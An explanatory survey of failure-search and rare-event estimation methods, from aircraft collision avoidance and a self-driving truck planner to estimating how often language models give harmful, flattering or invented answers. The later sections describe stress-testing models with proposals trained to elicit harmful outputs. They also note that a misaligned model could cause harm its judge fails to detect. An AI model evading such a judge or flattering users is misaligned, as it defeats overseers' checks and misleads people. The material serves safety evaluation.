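Any general-purpose optimiser can try to minimise the robustness r(x). Simulated annealing, for example, at first accepts some steps that increase r(x), so that it can escape a local minimum. Corso and colleagues warn that robustness can be hard to minimise because it may have sharp corners, and because a variable measured in large units can dominate the others. Rescaling the variables helps if their ranges are known. Another remedy is to keep a separate robustness value for each variable and learn during the search which one to reduce.

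An optimiser that continues after the first failure moves towards extreme cases. In the two-corner example, (10, 10) has a robustness of −7, far below the 0 of (3, 3), but its density is more than 10³⁹ times lower. The cost has to include the likelihood if the search is to find likely failures. Corso and colleagues describe a cost that equals robustness for safe runs and −p(x) for failing ones, and a smoother alternative that rewards likelihood in both. The smoother version's result depends on a weight λ that the engineer chooses. If the cost in the two-corner example is r(x) − λ log p(x), the minimum in the right corner's direction is at x₁ = x₂ = 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.1, the search ends at (5, 5), which is needlessly extreme, and with λ = 0.25 it ends at (2, 2), which is safe.

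### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing (AST) chooses the disturbances one time step at a time. The most detailed account is by Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*. They write the search as a Markov decision process, a standard model of step-by-step decisions in which an agent picks an action in each state, moves to a new state and receives a reward. In AST, the agent is an adversary. The state is the simulator's state, the action is the next disturbance, and the simulator computes what happens next, including the response of the system under test. The rewards are:

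- log p(xₜ | sₜ) at each step, where sₜ is the current state,
- a bonus B ≥ 0 at the end if the run failed,
- −d at the end if it didn't, where d is the miss distance, such as the closest distance between two aircraft.

The log-likelihoods add up to log p(x), so a failing run has a total reward of log p(x) + B. The bonus B is the same for every failure, regardless of severity, so the most likely failing run has the highest total reward among failures.

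The bonus B must be large enough for a failing run to beat a safe one. If the two-corner example is treated as a run of two steps, with d equal to the robustness, the failure at (3, 3) has a log p(x) of −10.84, while the best safe run, (0.5, 0.5), has a total reward of −4.59. An agent with B below 6.25 would therefore learn to prefer the safe run. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) instead describes the aircraft application with an infinite penalty for ending without a failure. Any failing run then beats a safe one, but without a miss distance the reward doesn't distinguish a near miss from an uneventful flight.

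Any reinforcement learning algorithm can then do the search. Lee and colleagues had to test aircraft software that came as a compiled program with a hidden internal state, so their agent could neither see the state nor set the disturbances. It could only choose the seed of the simulator's random number generator at each step. The same seeds always reproduce the same run, so the agent can return to any earlier situation by replaying them. It explores the possible sequences with Monte Carlo tree search:

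1. Start at the beginning of the run and choose among the seeds already tried there. Pick the one with the highest Q + c √(ln N / n), where Q is the average later reward after this seed, n is how often the search has used it, N is the number of visits to this point, and c sets how much to explore.
2. Add a new random seed whenever the number of seeds at this point is below 0.5 N^0.85. A point with 100 visits may have about 25.
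3. On reaching a point that is new to the search, finish the run with random seeds.
4. Update the averages along the path, and save the run if its total reward is the highest so far.

The second term in step 1 favours seeds that the search has rarely tried. Each random seed produces a disturbance drawn from the disturbance model, so the search picks the most useful of many ordinary draws. It can't adjust a disturbance slightly, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated disturbances. Koren and colleagues also used deep reinforcement learning for the crosswalk car, with a neural network as the adversary.

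### Near misses between aircraft

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, a collision-avoidance system that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing to replace TCAS. When two aircraft are some 20 to 40 seconds from a possible collision, such a system issues advisories telling the pilots to climb, descend or hold their vertical speed. A failure was a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The disturbances were the pilots' own manoeuvres, drawn from a statistical model of US airspace radar data. Simulated pilots obeyed the first advisory after five seconds and later ones after three.

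Lee and colleagues searched 100 two-aircraft encounters with 2,000 iterations each and found near collisions in 18. Plain Monte Carlo found none in the same computing time. In one of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay, so the pilot who was now lower began to climb toward the other aircraft.

A search of 100 three-aircraft encounters found near collisions in 25. Some of these came from a flaw in how aircraft coordinate. ACAS X coordinates them in pairs, with one aircraft going up and the other down, so an aircraft between two others may receive conflicting messages. It then normally stays level while the others fly around it. In the encounters AST found, all three aircraft received conflicting messages and the same instruction, so they gained no vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

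None of these counts estimates how often ACAS X fails. In about six million simulated encounters from the same statistical model, a later version had a near-collision probability of 1.7 × 10⁻⁴, compared with 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for TCAS. The search's 18% is about a thousand times higher because it is the share of starting situations, already chosen to be dangerous, for which the search found at least one disastrous sequence of manoeuvres. Lee and colleagues point out that, for the other 82 situations, it is unclear whether no such sequence exists or the search missed it.

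They also give the probability density of each encounter, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the one with the altitude crossing, as an unnormalised measure of its likelihood. These densities are hard to compare because each is a product with one factor per time step, and the encounters differ in length. That encounter lasted 36 seconds, while another lasted 48. If the disturbance were a single normal variable with standard deviation 1, each factor would be at most 0.4, so twelve more steps would lower the density by a factor of at least 60,000 even if nothing unusual happened in them. Comparing how often two kinds of encounter occur requires the probability of a region of similar encounters for each kind.

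A variant of AST searches for encounters that one system handles and the other doesn't. It runs two simulators with the same seeds and rewards a failure in the first and a wide miss in the second. From 2,700 starting situations, it found 10 encounters in which only ACAS X had a near collision and 22 in which only TCAS did. Lee and colleagues found this difference reassuring because Monte Carlo studies also favour ACAS X. But with so few cases, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in 20 if both kinds were equally easy to find. The individual encounters are more informative than the counts. ACAS X alerts later than TCAS to avoid unnecessary alarms, and in some encounters with fast climbs or descents, this left too little time.

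### From the nearest failure to a probability

Structural engineers have long turned a single most likely failure into an estimate of p. Their *first-order reliability method* dates from the 1970s and 1980s, and *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) describes it and its second-order extension as perhaps still the most important results behind modern design codes. *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012) sets it out in four steps:

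1. Transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables.
2. Find the failure closest to the origin, called the *design point*. In these variables it is also the most likely failure.
3. Replace the boundary between safe and failing inputs with a flat surface through the design point, at right angles to the line from the origin.
4. Calculate the probability beyond this surface. It is Φ(−β), where β is the distance from the origin to the design point.

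The method is popular because it needs very few runs. In two examples from *Programming Geotechnical Reliability Algorithms using Generative AI* (2025), the search for the design point took six and seven iterations.

In the two-corner example, the design points are (3, 3) and (−3, 3), each √18 ≈ 4.24 from the origin. Each gives Φ(−4.24) = 1.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate for both corners is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, about six times the true value of 3.64 × 10⁻⁶. The flat surface at (3, 3) is the line x₁ + x₂ = 6, and the method counts everything beyond it as a failure, including safe points such as (5, 2).

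When the boundary bends the other way, the estimate is too low. *FORM-based global reliability sensitivity analysis of systems with multiple failure modes* (2024) includes a two-input problem whose safe region lies under a parabola. Using both design points gives an estimate of 2.82 × 10⁻³, close to the Monte Carlo value of 3.02 × 10⁻³. A search that stopped at the nearer point would have given 1.8 × 10⁻³, which is 39% too low.

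With hundreds of disturbances, even slight bending can make the estimate useless. Suppose a system with 600 independent standard normal disturbances fails when

x₁ + 0.005 (x₂² + x₃² + … + x₆₀₀²) ≥ 5.

The nearest failure has x₁ = 5 and all the other variables at zero, so the first-order estimate of the failure probability is Φ(−5), or 2.9 × 10⁻⁷. But in an ordinary run, the squares of the other 599 variables add up to about 599 and contribute 3 of the 5 units needed for failure. The true failure probability is about 2.4%, more than 80,000 times the estimate. Even if an adversarial search found the most likely failure exactly, an engineer who judged the system by how improbable that failure looks would greatly underestimate the risk.

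The share of a search's own runs that fail is no better a guide to the failure probability. An agent that has learned to choose (3, 3) fails every time. If both corners started at 5 instead of 3, an agent that had learned to choose (5, 5) would also fail every time, even though the failure probability would be 22 million times lower.

### A commercial truck planner

Warner and colleagues compared AST, DiFS (the diffusion-based failure sampler) and plain Monte Carlo on the planning software of Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company. In the test scenario, a vehicle cuts in ahead of the truck, and the disturbance is an error in the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. The error across the road has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres plus about 6 millimetres per metre of lateral distance, much smaller than the error along the road. The noise model is an upper limit from a safety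 requirement, so a collision shows a weakness that a permitted sensor could expose, but gives little information about the truck's actual sensor errors.

AST and DiFS each trained on 1,000 runs before the test:

| | Plain Monte Carlo | AST | DiFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Average log-likelihood | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |
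| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.52 |

AST is clearly the cheapest way to find a collision with this planner. The costs are for cloud computing at $1.20 an hour and leave out training. If training and the collisions found during it are included, a collision costs about 1.5 cents with AST and 61 cents with DiFS. The plain Monte Carlo runs cost about $31 and found no collisions.

AST's collisions are much less likely, though. If the runs were equally long, the gap in log-likelihood would mean that a typical AST collision has a density about 10⁶⁰⁰ times lower than a typical DiFS collision. AST is supposed to find the most likely failure, so the search must have stopped far from its goal. The agent had learned to cause collisions reliably, but with far more noise than necessary. When the researchers changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction, the same agent still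 caused a collision in all 200 runs. They read this as a sign that the noise pattern generalises, but very strong noise would produce the same result.

The tuning experiments show that the 94.6% is a poor measure of the planner. With the same planner and noise model, AST caused collisions in 96% of its runs at a learning rate of 0.0003 and in 3% at 0.001. A smaller penalty for ending without a collision generally made the noise more plausible and the collisions less frequent, the same trade-off as in the two-corner example.

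DiFS was still far from sampling only failures. Nearly 97% of its test runs were safe, and just nine ended in a collision. To avoid four of those collisions, the truck would have had to brake at more than 7 metres per second squared, which is beyond what its brakes can deliver. The researchers attribute the other five to the planner. Another ten runs were near misses, in which the vehicles came within 1.5 seconds of a collision.

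Warner and colleagues used principal component analysis to see what 300 AST failures had in common. Each component is a pattern of noise over time. They grouped the patterns into three clusters and turned each cluster back into a typical noise sequence, which they call an "eigenfailure". All three caused collisions when replayed in the original scenario and in similar ones. The patterns were strongest just before the collision, which shows when the planner is most sensitive to position errors. Errors along the road varied more between failures than errors across it, and the first three components explained only 40% of their variance.

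These patterns give engineers something specific to reproduce and investigate, but they depend on the agent as well as the planner. Warner and colleagues note that AST tended to settle on a single kind of failure. The eigenfailures also contained an error to the right that didn't contribute to the collision. Analyzing DiFS failures would reveal more about the planner, although 33 collisions, including those from training, is a small sample. Monteiro and colleagues use Shapley effects to assign responsibility to inputs, but this method requires failures in their natural proportions, which AST doesn't provide.

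The study didn't estimate a failure probability with any of the methods, so the only upper bound on that probability comes from applying the rule of three to the collision-free Monte Carlo runs.

### Failures left after repair

Engineers can also use failures to improve a design. If the failures come from a narrow search, the improved design may look safe only because the search can no longer find its failures. Dawson and Fan tested this by comparing their sampling method with adversarial gradient descent.

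Both approaches alternate between looking for failures and changing the design. Let θ be the numbers that describe the design, such as the planned paths of a drone swarm, and let J(θ, x) be the cost of a run, which is high for severe failures. The sampling method repeats these steps:

1. Given the current failures x₁, …, xₙ, sample several new designs from a distribution proportional to p₀(θ) exp(−(1/n) Σ J(θ, xᵢ)). The factor p₀(θ) keeps the designs within what the engineer considers reasonable, and the exponential favours those that handle the current failures well.
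2. Choose the best of these designs.
3. Sample new failures for it from the severity-weighted distribution p(x) exp(J(θ, x)).

Adversarial gradient descent replaces the sampling with optimisation. It starts from several disturbance sequences and follows the gradient from each one until the likelihood-adjusted cost stops rising. A third method optimises the design against a fixed set of random disturbances.

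All three methods had the same number of simulator runs. Dawson and Fan then tested each final design on 100,000 random draws from the disturbance model. In one problem, a drone formation has to stay in radio contact in uncertain wind, and in another, a power grid has to keep working when transmission lines fail. In both, adversarial gradient descent and the random method produced designs that handled every failure those methods had predicted but still failed badly in many of the 100,000 test runs. Only the sampling method predicted how badly its own designs could perform.

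A likely reason is that gradient descent stops at the nearest peak, while a sampler keeps moving and can find others. The engineer then repairs the design against only five or ten failures in each round, so it matters a lot that they may all be alike. Gradient descent did find useful failures on a third problem, in which robots search for hidden opponents, so optimisation doesn't always fail. Designs from the random method sometimes had a lower average cost than those from sampling, which were prepared for difficult conditions. Dawson and Fan suggest also including ordinary conditions in the repair step.

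In RADIUM, Dawson and colleagues apply the method to robots with cameras. They stress that once the controller has changed, old counterexamples no longer show where it is weak. RADIUM therefore updates the failures throughout the repair, starting with likely ones and gradually moving to more severe ones. The team also tested the results on a real car at one-tenth scale. Failures predicted in simulation also occurred on the car, and in 20 random situations the repaired controller failed about a fifth as often as the original. With so few trials, this factor is only approximate.

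A controller can fail less often without being better. In the simulated highway task, the car is supposed to overtake two other vehicles, but the repaired controller avoided the risky overtaking manoeuvre. An engineer would have to decide whether avoiding it counts as a repair.

### When finding a failure is enough

Many engineering decisions don't require a failure probability. The three-aircraft coordination problem is a flaw in the logic, and a designer would want to fix it whether it occurs once in a million flights or once in a billion. During development, when the software changes every week, a search that finds a new collision overnight is more useful than an estimate of p that takes a month and applies to an old version.

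One failure can be enough to reject a design as too dangerous if the engineer knows something about the shape of the failure region. In the right corner of the two-corner example, making either disturbance more extreme never turns a failure into a safe run. Since the run at (3, 3) fails, every point beyond it also fails, so p is at least 0.00135², or 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. If the requirement is a failure probability below 10⁻⁶, that single run is enough to show that the design doesn't meet it. Plain Monte Carlo would take about 274,000 runs to expect one failure.

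Adversarial search also depends less on the disturbance model. In the two-corner example, a 10% error in the standard deviation, heavier tails or a correlation of 0.5 would change p considerably, but (3, 3) would remain a most likely failure. Lipkis and Agogino similarly argue that in reinforcement learning the disturbance model is used only as part of the reward, so an agent trained with a slightly wrong model should still find useful failures. Falsification with robustness alone needs no probabilities, though the engineer still has to limit the disturbances to what is physically possible.

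A disturbance model may not make sense when the disturbances come from an attacker. Someone who feeds a truck false position signals doesn't draw them from a normal distribution, and will repeat an attack that works, however rare those signals are in ordinary driving. The engineer needs to know whether the attacker could produce a harmful signal and how hard it is to find, which an adversarial search tests directly.

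A search that finds nothing is much less useful, since the rule of three doesn't apply to it. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), stress testing and failure probability estimation may not cover every scenario, so neither guarantees how a system will perform.

### Searching first, then estimating

The failures from a search can also be a starting point for estimating p. In the two-corner example, an engineer would centre the normal distributions for importance sampling on the two design points. Finding these points is the difficult part, and the weights then correct the probability, as long as the search has found both corners.

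In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a neural network to predict where failures are likely. They tested systems trained by reinforcement learning. Each run either failed or didn't, so there was no robustness value to guide a search. One system, a simulated humanoid that has to stay standing, fell once in 110,000 runs. Collecting enough falls to train a predictor would have taken longer than training the humanoid.

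The failure predictor f(x) learns from data collected earlier in training, when the controller was worse and fell often. It takes the starting conditions x and a description of the controller's stage of training, and estimates the probability of failure. The overall level of its estimates doesn't have to be right. If it rates one starting position as 100 times as risky as another, the search can use that ratio even if both probabilities are ten times too high.

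To find a failure, they draw many starting conditions from the disturbance model, run the simulator only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeat. To estimate p, they use importance sampling with the proposal

q(x) proportional to p(x) √f(x).

The square root appears because x no longer determines the outcome. The controller and its environment also behave randomly, so the same x fails in some runs and not in others. The variance of the estimate depends on the integral of p(x)² f(x) / q(x), and this proposal minimizes that integral if f(x) is the true probability of failure. When every x either always fails or never fails, √f(x) equals f(x), and the proposal is the failure distribution.

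Sampling from the proposal is simple. Draw x from the disturbance model, keep it with probability √f(x), and run the simulator only on those that remain. The estimate is

p̂ = Z × (average of 1[run fails] / √f(x) over the simulated runs),

where Z is the average of √f(x) over a large sample from the disturbance model. Computing Z takes only the neural network, which is much faster than the simulator.

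The second test system was a simulated racing car that has to stay clear of the walls on random tracks:

| Task | System | Plain Monte Carlo | With the predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure | Racing car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs | 198 times |
| Find one failure | Humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs | 3,100 times |
| Estimate p within a factor of 3 | Racing car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs | 14 times |
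| Estimate p within a factor of 3 | Humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs | 34 times |

The first two rows are medians over five controllers, so the reductions don't exactly match the ratios of the other columns. The last two rows are for 95% confidence.

For the humanoid, the same predictor reduces the runs needed to find a failure by a factor of 3,100, but it reduces the runs needed to estimate the failure probability p by a factor of only 34. To find a failure, the search can keep testing the riskiest starting positions. An estimate of p also has to include failures from positions that look fairly safe, because there may be very many such positions. Even the factor of 34 is enough that estimating p takes fewer runs than training the controller.

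Uesato and colleagues argue that their results also show good coverage, because the variance would be very large if the proposal rarely sampled some important failures. This is true over many repetitions, but a single sample can miss a failure mode without any sign that it has. Their comparison with reference values from up to 20 million plain Monte Carlo runs is stronger evidence. An estimate that missed half of the failure probability would still fall within their tolerance of a factor of 3, although they report similar results with other tolerances.

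The method assumes that the finished controller fails in ways related to how its weaker predecessors failed. If training has removed the old failures and introduced a new kind, the predictor may steer the runs away from the new failures. As a safeguard, Uesato and colleagues suggest running plain Monte Carlo alongside and using its estimate if it finds several failures. This takes at most twice as many runs as plain Monte Carlo, but the safeguard can't reveal failures too rare for plain Monte Carlo to find.

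Lipkis and Agogino combine search and sampling in another way. They start a Markov chain at the most likely failure that AST finds, because the chain needs an initial failing sequence and random draws rarely provide one. They then estimate p with path sampling instead of the importance sampling in their earlier work, which could have very large variance.

One test problem is a drone that has to hover in the middle of a square, with a deliberate programming error in its controller. The controller should do nothing while |x| + |y| is small, where x and y give the drone's position relative to the centre. Instead, it checks whether the difference between |x| and |y| is small, so the drone gets no correction in corridors along the square's diagonals. Random gusts seldom push it all the way down a corridor, so ordinary testing would probably miss the error. Reinforcement learning found the corridors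 in about 10,000 runs. The chain then produced a large set of failures in ten million runs, while plain Monte Carlo found none in the same number.

Lipkis and Agogino write that starting a chain at the most likely failure eliminates the early phase in which its draws aren't yet representative. This is roughly true for their short runs. But in a run with 600 disturbances, the most likely failure has far less noise than a typical one, so the chain would first have to move away from it.

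The chain can also retain biases from the search. The hovering problem is symmetric, so each of the four corridors should contain a quarter of the failures. The published samples still showed some asymmetries from the learned policy, which Lipkis and Agogino expect to fade as the chain continues. This is plausible for a drone with short corridors that meet in the middle. But if the failure modes were far apart, the chain would probably stay in the mode where AST started it.

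## Estimating rare outputs of language models

Researchers now use the same methods to estimate how often a language model produces a particular kind of output. A language model reads a prompt made of tokens, which are words or parts of words. It computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary, converts the logits to probabilities, picks the next token, and repeats until the response is complete. A failure could be a harmful answer or a command that deletes important data. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times a day.

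### Random prompts and random responses

Let p(x) be the probability that a user sends prompt x, and Q(x) the probability that the model's response to x is a failure. The overall failure probability is

p = Σ p(x) Q(x), summed over all prompts.

One problem is to estimate how often prompts from a known distribution trigger a behaviour. If the model always picks the token with the highest logit, each prompt always produces the same response, so Q(x) is either 0 or 1. The prompt is then the disturbance and p(x) is the disturbance model, much as in validating a vehicle.

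A different question is how often repeated sampling on one fixed prompt produces the behaviour, which is Q(x) itself. Chatbots usually pick each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt may lead to 9,999 refusals and one harmful answer. Here the disturbances are the random choices of tokens y₁, y₂, …, and the disturbance model is

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

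Unlike a disturbance model for wind or pedestrians, this one is exact once engineers fix the sampling settings, because the language model computes every factor.

Text is harder to search than sensor noise because a token can't change by a small amount. A gradient can suggest which token to replace, but the replacement may change the meaning of the whole sentence. There is also no obvious robustness value. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) points out that the ideal measure of progress would be the probability that a partial response ends in failure. But before the first token, this is the same probability one is trying to estimate.

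A simulator can detect a collision by measuring a distance, but detecting a harmful answer usually takes a second language model as a judge. The judge's mistakes distort the estimate in much the same way as a simulator's, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms across a very large number of harmless responses. If Q(x) is one in a million and the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, the flagged share is about 100 times the true probability. People can read the flagged responses and remove the false alarms, but any harmful responses the judge missed remain among millions of unflagged ones. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used such judges in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* and warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harm that the judge doesn't detect.

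### Four estimators for random prompts

Work on language models started with the first question. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) uses eight input distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, English words in random order and fragments of Python code. The tokens in each input are independent. The rare event, with a true probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵, is that the model's next token is one particular target. The paper tests three small transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two and four layers.

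The comparison covered two importance sampling methods and two methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations. Each method had a budget of roughly 2¹⁶ (65,536) model runs. The reference probabilities came from running each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution.

*Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling* changes how likely each token is at each position in the prompt:

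qᵢ(xᵢ) proportional to pᵢ(xᵢ) exp(sᵢ(xᵢ)/T).

The score sᵢ(xᵢ) is the average gradient of the target's logit with respect to having token xᵢ at position i, and the temperature T controls how strongly the scores affect the sampling. The method draws 256 inputs, updates the scores from their gradients, and repeats this 256 times. It can't represent interactions between tokens, such as when a target becomes likely only if the last two tokens are the same.

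*Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling* can, because it weights whole inputs by the target's logit M(x):

q(x) proportional to p(x) exp(M(x)/T).

This is the severity-weighted distribution again, with the logit as the cost. A Markov chain samples from it by replacing one token at a time, with gradients to suggest replacements. The normalising constant is unknown, so Wu and Hilton estimate it from the same chain. With that choice, the estimate simplifies to a weighted share of the inputs in the chain:

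p̂ = Σ 1[xⱼ produces the target] exp(−M(xⱼ)/T) / Σ exp(−M(xⱼ)/T).

If every input in the chain produced the target, p̂ would be 1 no matter how rare the target was, so the temperature has to be high enough for the chain to also include ordinary inputs. Wu and Hilton tuned the temperature on more common tokens, with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³.

The activation methods use random inputs instead of searching for inputs that produce the target. These models compute the logits in their last step from a vector of 512 numbers. *Quadratic Logit Decomposition* collects this vector for 65,536 random inputs and rescales the vectors so that their coordinates are uncorrelated. It then splits each one into a part a along a chosen direction and a remainder b. If a and b were independent, one could pair any a with any b, which would turn 65,536 vectors into 4.3 billion. The estimate is the share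 of these pairs for which the target has the highest logit. The chosen direction points to the shortest rescaled vector that produces the target. This vector plays the same role as the design point in the first-order reliability method.

Suppose a and b are independent standard normal variables and the target appears when their sum exceeds a high threshold. If the target has probability p, pairing reduces the number of samples needed from about 1/p to about 1/√p, or from 100 million to 10,000 when p is 10⁻⁸. If the target's appearance depends only on a, pairing doesn't help.

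The fourth method, *Gaussian Logit Difference*, is a simple baseline. It measures how far the target's logit usually falls short of the highest logit and extrapolates with a normal curve.

### Scores and results

Wu and Hilton scored each estimate p̂ with the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1,

which is zero for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7 and one ten times too high a loss of 1.4. These are the averages over the eight distributions:

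| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Gaussian Logit Difference | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Quadratic Logit Decomposition | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Independent-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Metropolis–Hastings importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

The constant stands in for plain sampling because a sample of 65,536 random inputs would usually not contain the target. This slightly understates how well plain sampling performs at the top of the range, where a target with probability 10⁻⁵ would appear in about half of samples of that size.

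Importance sampling did best, and the Markov chain's advantage on the largest model suggests that combinations of tokens matter more there. But a loss of 1.48 corresponds to always underestimating by a factor of 3.8 or always overestimating by a factor of 11. The losses also varied widely between distributions. On the four-layer model, the Markov chain's loss was 0.55 for one distribution and 2.30 for another, where the constant guess had a loss of 2.49.

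The loss is infinite for an estimate of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have these probabilities in practice. They propose a loss that needs no such adjustment:

∫ (t − p) (t + ε)^(−α) dt, from p to p̂.

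The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α sets how much more the loss penalises underestimates than overestimates. With ε = 0, the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss when α = 2 and penalises both kinds of error equally when α = 1.5.

### Estimating without an example

An importance sampling estimate is zero unless at least one draw produces the behaviour. Wu and Hilton conclude that importance sampling is at least as hard as finding an adversarial input. For some systems, finding one is computationally infeasible even though the probability is easy to estimate. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. There is no practical way to find an input that produces a given hash, but treating the hash as a random 256-bit number gives a probability of about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

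Another aim is to use the estimate in training. If the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent can lower it. With importance sampling, this amounts to adversarial training, where engineers find inputs that cause failures and train the model on them. An activation method could in principle reduce failures that nobody has found an example of. But if the method's assumptions were wrong, training could lower the estimate without making failures rarer.

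These assumptions are the weak point of Quadratic Logit Decomposition. When the method was given far more samples than its budget allowed, its accuracy improved and then levelled off, but stayed below that of importance sampling. Rescaling makes a and b uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

Parulekar and Liu replace the pairing with splitting. They fit a heavy-tailed distribution to the rescaled vectors and move a population of vectors towards the target in stages. They use the gap between the target's logit and the highest other logit as the robustness value. The vectors are continuous, so a Markov chain can take small steps. But the fitted distribution still treats the coordinates as independent, and some of the vectors may not correspond to any possible text.

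On Wu and Hilton's benchmark, the best method depended on the loss. When the loss penalized overestimates and underestimates equally (α = 1.5), splitting did best on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with Quadratic Logit Decomposition on the two-layer model. When it penalized underestimates more, Quadratic Logit Decomposition beat splitting because it tends to overestimate. Individual estimates are still unreliable, with errors whose standard deviations across tokens ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. The reference values are also uncertain, because 2³² inputs produce a token with probability 10⁻⁹ only about four times, which gives a relative error of 48%.

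Parulekar and Liu also describe a recent method by Hilton and others that computes a network's expected outputs from its weights, without sampling. It can outperform Monte Carlo, including for rare events, but it applies to wide networks with random weights and normally distributed inputs, not to trained language models.

### Ten thousand answers to the same prompt

Angell and colleagues study the second question. They sent 313 harmful requests from a benchmark called StrongREJECT to five models with safety training, without any attempt to disguise the requests. A small language model trained for the purpose judged the responses. The table shows how many requests received a harmful answer:

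| Model | When always picking the likeliest token | At least once in 10,000 random responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A test with one response per request would miss most of these failures. The right-hand column is also very sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, 63% of the requests would have at least one flagged response even if the model never failed. The judge's error rate on Olmo-3-7B's harmless responses must be lower, at most about 2 in 100,000, because that rate alone would produce the whole 17.9%. The judge might make more mistakes on models that phrase their refusals differently.

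To estimate Q(x) with fewer responses, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. The proposal is a modified version of the model that is more likely to give harmful answers. To keep the weights even, they mix its token probabilities with the original model's and sample only from the original model after a set number of tokens. Those later tokens have the same probability under the proposal and the original model, so they don't affect the weight. The team chooses the settings with the cross-entropy method on a tenth of the requests and uses one proposal per model for all requests.

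Most importance sampling estimates from 1,000 responses per request agreed with plain sampling estimates from 10,000. Angell and colleagues report that importance sampling needs 10 to 20 times fewer responses than plain sampling, and that 500 are enough for probabilities around 10⁻⁴. They also estimated how often two models flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 leading questions for each behaviour. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

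The reference values are little help in checking estimates below 10⁻⁴, where 10,000 responses contain one failure on average. The comparison also leaves out requests for which plain sampling found no failures. If the true probability is 10⁻⁵, only about one request in ten stays in the comparison, and its reference value is at least ten times too high. Some published estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4, and the experiment doesn't test whether they are right.

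### Rarer events with known answers

Yang and colleagues chose events that need no judge and have accurate reference values down to 10⁻⁹. Their models were GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2 with 2.6 billion. In the simplest test, the prompt is fixed and the event is that a given token v appears somewhere in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Its probability equals the average, over ordinary responses, of

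Σ P(next token is v | the response so far), summed over the steps before v first appears.

Every response contributes to this average, even if v never appears in it, so the reference values for the rarest events have relative errors of only about 1%. The method being tested doesn't use this formula, only whether the event happened.

The proposal is a copy of the model, further trained to make the event more likely while staying close to the original. Both goals matter. If a share r of the proposal's draws produce the event, the relative variance of the estimate from N draws is

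(1/N) × ((1 − r)/r + D/r),

where D measures how unevenly the weights vary among the draws that produce the event. For the pair of normal distributions in the two-corner example, r is 0.25 and D is about 3.8. The first term is then 3 and the second about 15, so uneven weights cause most of the error. During training, the algorithm monitors the effective sample size and holds the copy closer to the original when the weights become too uneven.

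Yang and colleagues measured how many draws each method needs for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the truth. Plain sampling needs about 3/p, as in the rule of three. These are results for GPT-2 Small, where a saving below 1 means that the method took more computing time than plain sampling:

| Event | Probability | Plain draws | Proposal draws | Saving in computing time, with training |
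|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, within 50 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 92 million | 1,100 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in order, within 10 | 0.0026 | 1,156 | 96 | 0.017 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in any order, within 10 | 0.0066 | 455 | 256 | 0.007 times |

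The first row is an average over ten events. Training is worthwhile only for rare events. For three tokens in order, the method used as much computing as plain sampling at an event probability somewhere between 10⁻⁴ and 3 × 10⁻⁵, and for more common events it used up to 59 times as much. When the tokens could appear in any order, the proposal had to cover six orders, and the method saved less computing. In the single-token test, Gemma-2 needed about four times as many proposal draws as GPT-2 Small.

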